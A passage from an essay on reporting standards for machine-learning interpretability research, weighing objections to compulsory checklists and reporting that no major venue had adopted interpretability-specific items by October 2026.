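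Standards could also discourage new methods. Disclosure items do little harm, because an author whose method has no baseline or random seed can write "not applicable" and give a reason. Compulsory tests are riskier. If every paper had to report a deletion test, researchers would have reason to favour methods that do well on it, even where masking inputs gives misleading results. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and would remove any that prove arbitrary. This is sensible, but they don't say who would decide when researchers disagree.

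Some engineers think practical success is enough. If adding a vector to a model's activations makes the model more polite, they see no need to prove how the vector works. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and test for it in realistic conditions. A team claiming only this effect doesn't need a section on identification assumptions, but it should still report how many prompts it tried, how it measured politeness and whether the model got worse at anything else.

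On balance, these objections justify keeping a checklist but making it short, with few compulsory tests and regular revisions. The ARRIVE trial is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that even a reasonable list may change little if journals only ask authors to complete it. A conference that wants a null comparison should therefore have a referee or an agent look for the result in the paper and the code.

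### Adoption by late 2026

As of October 2026, no major machine-learning conference, journal or AI laboratory appears to have adopted reporting items specific to interpretability. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that the proposal for a shared auditing platform and a similar one based on the philosophy of science "remain largely conceptual", and that the field still needs standard evaluation protocols and established reporting practices. Three of the survey's authors also worked on the platform proposal, so they would probably have known of any adoption and had good reason to mention it.

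The closest existing requirements, the NeurIPS checklist and MI-CLAIM, have no items on the baseline used for an attribution or on comparison with a model that has random weights. Some laboratories may have stricter internal rules, but outside readers can't use unpublished rules to judge a paper.
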